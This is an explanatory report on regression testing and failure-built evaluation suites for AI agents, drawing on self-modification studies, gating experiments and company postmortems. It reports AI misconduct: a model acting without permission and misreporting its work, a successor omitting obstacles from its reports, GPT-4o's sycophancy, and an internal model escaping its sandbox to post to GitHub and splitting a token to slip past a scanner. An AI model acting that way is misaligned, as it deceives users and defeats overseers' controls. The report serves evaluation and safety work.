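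Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reports that in testing the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not name.

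This is a clear example of test results stopping the release of a version that had improved in another respect. It isn't evidence for suites built from production failures, because neither the press coverage nor OpenAI's statements show that the tests came from such failures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI confirmed only that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

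OpenAI has tests built from production failures, but those in the GPT-6 Astra system card mainly cover harmful requests and factual errors, which were not the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. Among the card's tests of scope and honest reporting, OpenAI built the hacking test in response to a real incident, but designed others around invented workplace situations or chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty. The simulation based on employees' work used past tasks whether or not anything had gone wrong in them. If OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, some of the cases may have come from real failures, but that is a guess.

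OpenAI also hasn't published the scores GPT-6.1 Astra needed to reach. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, welcomed the decision to scrap the model but objected that it was left to a private company alone.

In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI therefore released it with a known regression in honest reporting, one of the two areas that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged it less serious, but outsiders can't tell which without the threshold and both models' scores.

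## What repairing known failures fixes and breaks elsewhere

When the shop's engineers add a date check to stop refunds like the one for the coat, they can rerun the suite and see which of the 50 results change. But they still won't know whether the agent now handles late returns of lamps, or how the check affects the hundreds of daily requests that are unlike any case in the suite. Researchers can measure these effects by choosing which failure an editor sees and then running the edited agent on many other tasks. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reports the most direct experiments of this kind.

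### Three measures of a repair

He starts with an agent that has failed some of its tasks and picks one of the failures at random. An editor, which can be the agent itself or another model, sees that failure and revises the agent. The revised agent attempts the tasks again, and He calculates three numbers, averaged over many revisions:

- *Directedness* is the repair rate of the failure shown, minus the repair rate of the agent's other failures.
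- *Category-level spread* is the repair rate of other failures in the same category as the one shown, minus the repair rate in the remaining categories.
- *Net score change* is the number of failures repaired minus the number of correct answers broken, divided by the number of tasks.

Suppose the shop's editor sees the coat failure. Of the other 19 open cases, four are late returns and 15 are something else. The new version passes the coat case, three of the four late returns and three of the 15 others, but breaks two of the 30 cases that used to pass. It repairs six of the 19 other failures (32%), so directedness is 68 points (100% minus 32%). Spread is 55 points (75% minus 20%), and the net change is +10 points (seven repairs minus two breakages, out of 50 cases).

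The comparison with the agent's other failures corrects for regression to the mean. If the editor ignored the failure it saw, that failure should be repaired about as often as any other. However, an edit that removes a cause common to every failure has a directedness of zero, even though it is very useful, because it helps them all equally.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine logs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, and in each round it picks one as the parent and often draws one of that parent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model, o1, reads the log of the failed attempt and proposes an improvement. A coding agent then edits the parent's code, and DGM tests the resulting child before deciding whether to add it to the archive. This random selection, together with the logs that DGM's developers published,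 let He measure directedness in edits the system had already made.

The logs contain 145 edits that meet the test's conditions. In 12 of them (8.3%), the child solved the task that had prompted the edit. Children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures, so about 16 repairs would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The 95% interval for the gap is −8.2 to +2.0 points, so there is no evidence that edits were more likely to fix the failures that prompted them. The test had about an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage, but it could have missed a small one.

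The way DGM passes on the failure may explain this result. It prompts o1 to propose general improvements, and the coding agent never sees the failure. For each of three different failures in one run, o1 proposed letting the agent replace a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That change may be a good idea, but it has little to do with any of the three failures.

In DGM's main run on SWE-bench Verified, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Some of these changes were due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points. In another run, DGM kept no archive, and every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. That run started at 20% and never exceeded 23.3% in 80 rounds.

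### How scores can rise when the average edit does nothing

The main run reached 50%, even though its edits achieved little on average. He tested whether selection could explain this by simulating DGM with edits whose true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The simulation used DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The best agents from the simulated runs had a median score of 51%, and most scored between 37% and 65%.

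DGM is more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents, so it tends to build on edits that happen to help and rarely on those that happen to hurt. After many rounds, the archive contains agents with several lucky edits behind them. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it was meant to explain, so it shows that selection is a sufficient explanation but doesn't rule out others. A rise in the shop's pass rate over 20 releases is evidence that the engineers keep good versions and discard bad ones, but it doesn't show that reading the traces helped them write better edits.

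Selection can also make an instruction look more effective than it is. DGM sometimes gave the editor a general goal instead of a failed task, such as reducing the number of runs that ended without any code change. Of 25 attempts at this goal, eight produced children that worked and reached the longer evaluation, and all eight had reduced the problem. Across all attempts, such an improvement was 10 percentage points more likely with the goal than without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

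Similarly, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic prompt improvement worked about as well when the feedback used deliberately wrong labels, according to He's summary. The paper also describes a successful prompt for logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, which effectively banned the answer "unknown". This rule is logically wrong, but it helped because the model tended to give up early and answer "unknown". More accurate instructions produced lower scores.

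### When repairs do more harm than good

The DGM edits passed through two models, and one of them never saw the failure. To avoid this, the editor in a later controlled experiment saw the failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories by following short written instructions. The same model acted as the editor and rewrote those instructions.

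Half of the experiment started from three lines of clean instructions, and the other half from the same lines plus three faulty rules: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and use set phrases for navigation questions. The agent did not follow the navigation rule, but the other two caused many failures.

| | Clean instructions | With faulty rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score before editing | 79.4% | 53.3% |
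| Repair rate of the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate of all failures | 28% | 25% |
| Correct answers broken | 31% | 11% |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Revisions that beat the original | 4 of 27 | 21 of 28 |

The editor did respond to the failure it saw, since in both halves its revisions repaired that failure much more often than others. But on the clean instructions, the average revision repaired about ten failures and broke about 44 correct answers. With the faulty rules, it repaired about 21 and broke about 11. Many of the failures under the faulty rules shared a cause, so correcting one rule could fix several. In that half, revisions repaired other failures in the same category as the one shown 21 points more often than failures in other categories. On the clean instructions, repairs did not detectably spread to related failures.

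Rewriting the instructions seems to have lowered the score in itself, whether or not the editor had a failure to learn from. When the editor of the clean instructions had no failure to work from, or only the name of a weak category, the score fell even further, by 35 to 38 points. None of these revisions beat the original, though there were only nine.

### The line that controlled the answer format

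One line of the clean instructions told the agent to keep its reasoning under 150 words and finish with a line beginning "Answer:". The editor often dropped this instruction while rewriting. Of the 1,201 correct answers that the revisions broke, only 42% became a different answer. In another 30%, the agent ran out of space before answering, in 16% it gave the answer in another format, and in 12% it stopped without an answer line.

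Revisions of the clean instructions lost 4.9 points on average when they kept the line and 26.0 when they rewrote it. The editor chose whether to keep the line, so other differences between the revisions may explain part of the gap. Allowing longer responses and accepting other answer formats cut the overall loss from 19.0 points to 9.8. About half of the loss therefore came from response length and answer format, but the average revision still made the agent worse.

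Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found the same weakness with much stronger models. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, using three automatic prompt optimizers that scored only the correctness of the answers. The prompts also required the model to cite its sources, keep answers short, say when it had too little information, and output only a JSON object. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the rewritten prompts raised correct answers by 21 to 34 points, but they also raised the share of responses with invalid or missing citations by 11 to 42 points.

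Nearly all of the new citation failures occurred because responses were cut off. The new prompts led Haiku to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and Han and Kim had capped responses at 200 tokens, so 14 to 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the truncation disappeared, the citations were as good as before, and accuracy rose further. The requirements were still in the prompts in 61 of 63 checks. An engineer who saw only the count of citation failures would have tried to fix the citations instead of the harness's token limit.

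The editor in He's experiment also made mistakes of this kind. In 12 cases it saw a failure caused by the rule about writing counts in words. The agent had written "five", as the rule required, but the correct answer was "5". In six of these cases, the editor concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule. Two of the 12 revisions stated the rule more firmly, and none removed its effect. The classification of the diagnoses is not very reliable, because the paper attributes it to an AI assistant in one place and to He in another, but the repair results don't depend on it. The shop could make the same mistake. If its system prompt wrongly gave a returns period of 60 days, an engineer might respond to the coat refund by adding "always follow the returns period".

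### Why a repair can look better in the suite than in use

He's explanation of the two outcomes comes down to a balance, which in simplified form is:

net change = (failures × share repaired − successes × share broken) / all tasks

The harm from an edit to an agent depends as much on how many tasks the agent already gets right as on the share of those tasks that the edit breaks. A suite built from failures has far fewer of these tasks than real use does, so an edit can raise the score on the suite while lowering the agent's success rate for customers.

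Suppose an edit repairs half of the agent's failures and breaks 10% of what used to work. In the shop's suite, with 20 failing cases and 30 passing ones, it repairs ten and breaks three, so the pass rate rises by 14 points. If the agent already handles 900 of its 1,000 daily requests correctly, the same edit repairs 50 requests a day and breaks 90. It improves the agent overall only if it breaks fewer than 5.6% of the requests that already work. The repair and breakage rates will rarely be the same in the suite and in production, but the example shows how an edit can greatly raise the pass rate on a suite of failures and still make the agent worse in production by breaking a small share of the requests that worked.

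### The held-out study

He followed this with a larger study and wrote the analysis plan before collecting the data. The harness now added the answer format, so the editor couldn't change it. He divided the rest of the instructions into seven modules, one general and one for each category of question. He also added a second small model, Phi-4-mini, and scored every revision on 240 questions that no editor had seen and that weren't used to choose between revisions.

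The effect of feedback depended on the model. Showing Qwen the failure on a question repaired that question 20 percentage points more often than showing it another failure from the same category. With Phi, the difference was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance.

Revising the instructions to fix the question shown did little for held-out questions unless the instructions contained a faulty rule. With Qwen, revising the clean instructions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, while revising those in which He had planted the rounding rule raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points. Qwen's revisions broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers, compared with 31% in the earlier experiment. Protecting the answer format probably explains much of the lower breakage, although the two studies differed in other ways.

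When the editor was limited to one module, the share of correct answers it broke fell by 0.6 percentage points with Qwen but rose by 2.4 points with Phi, so smaller edits were not reliably safer. Choosing the right place to edit mattered more. After Qwen saw a failure unrelated to arithmetic, its revisions repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rounding rule when it could change only the arithmetic module, but 8% when it could rewrite everything.

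The last part of the study is closest to the shop's situation. The agent answered questions about a simulated shop's orders and products by writing short programs that used helper functions from a library the editor could change. The library contained three deliberately planted bugs: one function read only the first page of orders, one used the subtotal instead of the amount paid, and one left out the last day of a period.

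Rewriting the whole library had little effect. About half of the working rewrites left the agent unchanged, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. When He limited the editor to the function responsible for the failure, accuracy rose by 11.2 points. Those revisions repaired 90% of the held-out failures caused by that bug but broke about 5% of correct answers. These results assume the faulty function is already known. A real team would have to find it first, and the figures don't measure how often an editor would succeed.

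Even without planted bugs, the same kind of limited edit raised accuracy by 9.8 points, because the agent kept making two mistakes of its own, giving a date in the wrong form and comparing dollars with cents. Mistakes like these are promising targets for a suite built from failures, since one repair fixes every request that triggers them. The editor also did as well when guided by a different failure from the same family as when guided by the target failure, which supports keeping only a few cases per cause.

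### How far these results apply to larger models

All of He's controlled experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, which edited themselves. The DGM logs come from stronger but now old models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each revision was scored once, and changing only the spacing in Phi's instructions moved its score by up to four points, as much as some of the reported effects. He also worked alone and kept the analysis plan in the study's own files instead of an independent registry. The paper does disclose its changes, including reruns of some revisions that had received the wrong feedback because of an error.

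More capable agents seem to do less damage when they make repairs. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied agents repairing programs that had stopped working after a change in their environment. Repairs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seldom harmed the programs' original behaviour, while repairs by open models often did. But the repairs helped only with the change that had prompted them. Under other changes, the programs handled 48% of simulated days correctly after the repair, compared with 47% before it.

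*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated environment before and after it made one edit to itself, running the old and new versions 48 times on each held-out task. The overall completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with increases on 60% of the tasks and decreases on 29%. With 48 runs per task, many of the smaller changes on individual tasks are probably noise, but the overall gain is well beyond chance.

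### Screening edits for regressions

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model edited a coding agent's harness and predicted the effect on each of 89 tasks. About a third of the fixes it predicted came true, roughly five times the rate expected from guessing. Its predictions of regressions were only about twice as good as guessing, and it foresaw just 11% of those that happened, so a team relying on its predictions instead of running a suite would have missed most regressions.

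The losses are considerable when nobody screens for them. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents with and without added libraries of written skills, in 18 combinations of agent, library and benchmark. With the libraries, agents solved 553 tasks they had failed without them, but failed 324 they had solved, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. At least two tasks broke in every combination. Some of these changes were probably due to chance.

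He's held-out study included a simple form of screening. The editor made up to three attempts, and the first one that scored at least as well as the original on a separate set of 180 questions was kept. The average changes in held-out accuracy were:

| Method | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite all the instructions | +1.2 points | +2.4 points |
| Rewrite all, with screening | +1.9 points | +3.7 points |
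| Editor chooses one module | +3.7 points | +0.5 points |
| Editor chooses one module, with screening | +3.7 points | +3.2 points |

Screening helped most where edits did the most damage. When Phi chose one module, edits broke 15.0% of correct answers without screening and 7.9% with it. Screening did not help when Qwen chose one module. These figures are only suggestive, because none of He's planned comparisons isolated the effect of screening. Screening works by discarding bad edits, so, as He points out, it doesn't improve the edits themselves.

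He then compared two eight-step editing loops, both with screening, against GEPA, a prompt optimizer that has a model reflect on failures and keeps the prompts that do best. All three had similar budgets. When the instructions started with the faulty rounding rule, the loops gained 14.5 and 13.3 points on the held-out questions and GEPA gained 14.4, in each case by removing the rule. When the instructions started clean, no method changed the average by more than 0.6 points. Each loop ran only eight times from each starting point and GEPA four times, so the comparison could easily have missed small differences between the methods, but the presence of an obvious fault mattered far more than which method was used.

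### Experiments with and without a gate

*SAGE* (2026) provides the clearest evidence in favour of a stricter gate. It compared a simple gate with one that pairs results task by task and applies a statistical test, using four models on five benchmarks. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the edits accepted by the statistical gate broke a smaller share of the tasks the agent could already solve, and in the other the gates tied. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of office questions, the share was 42.8% with the simple gate and zero with the statistical one.

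A gate can achieve a low regression rate by accepting almost no edits, so the final scores are more informative than that rate. DeepSeek-V4 scored 45.1% on the office questions with the statistical gate, compared with 32.9% with the simple one, and 48.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 34.2%. Accepting a bad edit is harmful in these systems because every later edit builds on it.

Two other experiments removed the gate. In *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), a system that improves the harness of an image generator, the regression rate rose from 1.9% to 13.9% without the validation step. In *ModularRSI* (2026), which edits the harness of an agent that works in a terminal, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 48.3%, a difference of about four tasks out of 89 that could be partly luck.

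Han and Kim's experiment shows how a gate can fail. Their strict gate rejected any new prompt that did worse on any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 candidates, so every run kept the original prompt and lost the entire accuracy gain. In three runs, even the original prompt failed the gate when they retested it, because one or two results had flipped. A looser version, which penalized broken requirements during the search, reduced new violations by 28 to 69% but lowered accuracy by 6 and 14 points for two of the optimizers. The strict gate had detected a real problem, but raising the response length limit would have fixed it while keeping the better prompts.

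A gate's record can also exaggerate its success. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a legal agent whose score swung by several points from one edit to the next. The gate kept only the best version so far, so the recorded score rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8% on ten tasks. But the best score so far can never fall, and it can rise by luck even if the edits do nothing, so the rise alone isn't evidence of improvement.

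Gates also let harmful edits through when they are bundled with useful ones. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) tested each edit that had survived an automated search separately on held-out tasks. In one navigation agent, a step that took a vote among three answers lowered the success rate by 7.0 points, while another edit from the same search raised it by 1.0. AgentDevel also bundles its edits, so it has the same weakness. Testing edits separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because two edits that each help can conflict when combined. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of two edits that change the same rule for retrying a failed step.

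A single harness may be the problem when different tasks need different behaviour. *HarnessX* (2026) found that repeatedly editing one harness stopped improving results on GAIA, a benchmark with a wide mix of tasks. Keeping separate versions for different tasks restored a steady gain, which reached 13.6 points. The shop could likewise write separate instructions for refunds and damaged parcels, so that a repair to one set couldn't affect the other.

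The number of repairs per breakage also depends on which examples the editor is given. In *HERO* (2026), a system that improves prompts used to write programs, edits fixed an average of 2.23 tasks for every one they broke when the editor was given both successes and failures, compared with 1.91 when it was given only failures. *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of editing based on failures improved a prompt, but many rounds based only on hard cases eventually made it worse. Feedback based only on successes also lowered accuracy in the same experiments. The shop's engineers could therefore start from a failure but also give the editor some correctly handled refunds to show what has to stay the same.

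### Repair by training

Failures can also be repaired by training the model instead of editing its instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each kind, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their scores. In the main experiments, they trained small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

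Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that greatly improved scores on two benchmarks but had no effect on another therefore scored zero overall. Opus received the names of these benchmarks and its scores on them, but not the test questions.

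The researchers held out another benchmark for each behaviour completely. On all ten behaviours, the method with the best score on the known benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose a method for further testing, so they needed a new test. They chose Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke the behaviour and grades the responses. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

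The variety of the benchmarks was essential. When Opus worked against a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%. A larger experiment on jailbreaks also produced large gains on the chosen benchmark and almost no average change on the others.

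The checks for side effects covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. All ten chosen methods passed, even though their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check would catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

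Further experiments trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters against ten harmful behaviours at once, and Petri graded all ten. Improving one seldom made another significantly worse. The main drawback was that the models became less willing to answer harmless requests, which the score didn't reward. Of the 73 methods rejected for the smaller model, 69 made it refuse too often. The highest-scoring method, at 48.0, was among them, and the best acceptable one scored 21.6.

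The test closest to a commercial product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples and found one, with about 2,400 examples, that brought the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released model scored 72%. Sonnet was trying to improve the model's score on that same audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through the further training a commercial model gets before release.

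## Measuring which regressions the suite catches and which reach users

Suppose the shop's gate correctly blocks nine bad versions in a year. That is a good record if one other regression reached customers and a poor one if 30 did. The number the shop needs is the share of all regressions that the suite stopped:

catch rate = regressions caught before release / (regressions caught before release + regressions that reached users)

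The shop can count the regressions the gate blocked, but it can count those that reached users only if someone noticed them. Any catch rate it calculates is therefore likely to be too high. Published accounts of regressions that reached users help explain why tests miss them.

### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and rules out a change in the service that runs the models.

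| Change | In use | Tests before release | How Anthropic found the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Users complained |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | No fault found | Users complained, and engineers then spent over a week confirming the cause |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | No regressions in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop |

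The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. On "high", Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. Its tests had detected the regression, a small loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much the loss would matter to users. It made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the higher default. Another test case would not have prevented this mistake, but a limit on acceptable losses, written down before the results came in, might have prevented it.

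The deletion bug was harder to detect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for previous edits on each turn. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because a shorter conversation costs less to reload. But after the first such break, Claude Code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

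Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a test that starts a new session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions even when engineers tried the public version.

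Some customers normally worked in sessions that had sat idle, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. A suite should cover the states that users' sessions are often in, which a team can find by counting session states in its traces.

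The length limits in the system prompt were 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't name it or say how many others it ran, so the drop could be due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Confirming such a small drop also takes many trials. By the formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 per version.

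The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar episode seven months earlier, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic admitting that its evaluations had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The 2026 bugs were different, so test cases built from the 2025 bugs would not have caught them, but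 the evaluations had much the same weakness both times.

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent will go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. The postmortem doesn't mention adding a test case for sessions that have sat idle, which a team with a failure-built suite would do first.

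### What one team's logs could show

The most detailed outside evidence is an audit of session logs that TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made between January 30 and February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call.

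These changes are large, but the audit, which Claude wrote, can't show what caused them. The ratio of reads to edits had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the first change on Anthropic's list. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that Opus 4.6 had arrived on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. The audit's good period therefore includes a change of model. In early March, the user also increased their simultaneous sessions from 1–3 to ten or more. The good period has only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs.

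One of the audit's most quoted figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user had added each phrase after Claude tried to stop early. A detector built from March failures will find more of them in March, and the audit doesn't report searching the February logs for the same phrases.

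InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the audit's symptoms as closely matching Anthropic's three causes. But the audit's data end on April 1, two weeks before the length limits were introduced, so the symptoms can't match all three. The data also cover only six days after the deletion bug was introduced. Anthropic's list may also be incomplete, because a commenter in a later discussion understood bcherny to be describing a separate fault that the postmortem omits, in which adaptive thinking gave the model too little reasoning.

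A team with its own traces can still use the audit's method. The team can plot reads per edit and interruptions per tool call for every release, without relying on user complaints or a grader.

### When users like the regression

A test on real users can also miss a regression if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

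Before OpenAI released the new model, the offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model. Two days after completing the rollout, it could tell that something was wrong, and it returned to the old version over the following days.

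The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, since an agent that refunds everyone would score very well. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

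### Turning incidents into evaluations

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the office chat program. The task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and rebuilt it later, so that the whole token never passed through the scanner.

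OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

This is close to the practice that a failure-built suite is meant to support. OpenAI reports that improving on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no before-and-after rates and no number of incidents or cases. It also changed the model, the monitoring and the controls available to users at about the same time, so even good figures would not isolate the effect of the evaluations.

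OpenAI also replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out first. OpenAI acknowledges that replays vary, but it doesn't report repeated trials or a count. OpenAI said it had found no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that statement covers internal use of this one model, and the Hugging Face breach happened in the same month.

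### Checks that never raise the alarm

*Blind to What They Can Fix* provides the figures that these company accounts lack, though for a different kind of check. Its researchers had agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a model at each step. They told the agents to list what each program relied on and to write a check for each item. The checks run while the program works, and the program raises an alarm if the evidence contradicts an item at least three times and more often than it confirms it.

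The researchers then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action does or how some data is formatted. They counted a failure when the program lost more than half of its usual score, and a miss when the alarm went off in fewer than half of the runs. The table covers programs by Codex and a much simpler detector that raises the alarm when successes fall below half their usual number.

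| Environment | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers for a simulated service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld, a daily report compiled from several apps | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% |

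In Seaquest, the agents' checks also went off in 21% of runs where nothing had changed, so they were not just cautious. The exact shares are uncertain because there are few failures outside Seaquest, and five of the changes caused 187 of Seaquest's 295 failures, counted across all the programs, including those without checks.

An example from Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, explains many of the misses. A Codex program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers made the divers swim away, so the submarine never reached one and the check never ran. Rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The shop could make the same mistake by checking the date on every refund. If a new version stopped issuing refunds, that check would have nothing to examine.

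Codex wrote better checks when the researchers added a paragraph saying that the agent would be called back for repairs only if a check failed. The share of failures that its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. All the new Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100% of AppWorld failures. These percentages don't apply to a suite that runs before release, but such a suite would probably miss failures for the same reason, since a case that tests one mechanism can pass while the agent fails at the task.

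### Replaying bad releases and planting faults

A team can check which regressions its own suite catches by running it on versions known to be bad. Releases the team had to withdraw are the easiest to find. For each one, the engineers run the withdrawn version and the one before it through the suite, and record whether the gate would have blocked the release. They have to leave out any case made from that incident, because it was written to catch that fault. If the remaining cases catch it, the suite covers more than the incidents it came from.

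Anthropic ran a back-test of this kind by giving its automated code reviewer the code changes that had introduced the deletion bug. With Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug, but with Opus 4.6 it didn't. The result comes from one bug, and the people who chose the repositories already knew where it was. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

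Most teams have too few bad releases for a reliable estimate, and a supplier may have retired the model that an old version used. They can get more data by planting faults, which programmers call mutation testing. The shop's engineers could make copies of the agent, each with one thing broken:

- the refund tool ignores the return deadline
- the order lookup returns only the first page of results
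- the harness drops earlier messages after an hour's break
- the system prompt loses the line about damaged parcels
- the harness calls a smaller model than usual.

People who know the suite well may unconsciously plant faults that it covers, so the faults should come from people who don't. In Seaquest, the checks missed 39% of failures under changes the researchers wrote themselves and 59% under changes from isolated sessions with no knowledge of the programs.

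The engineers also have to confirm that each fault does harm by running the broken version on realistic requests outside the suite. Many faults will be harmless, as were most of the altered tools that Chronicle's tests failed to flag. The engineers should also run some harmless changes and an unchanged copy through the gate to check that it lets them pass, because a gate that blocks everything will catch every planted fault.

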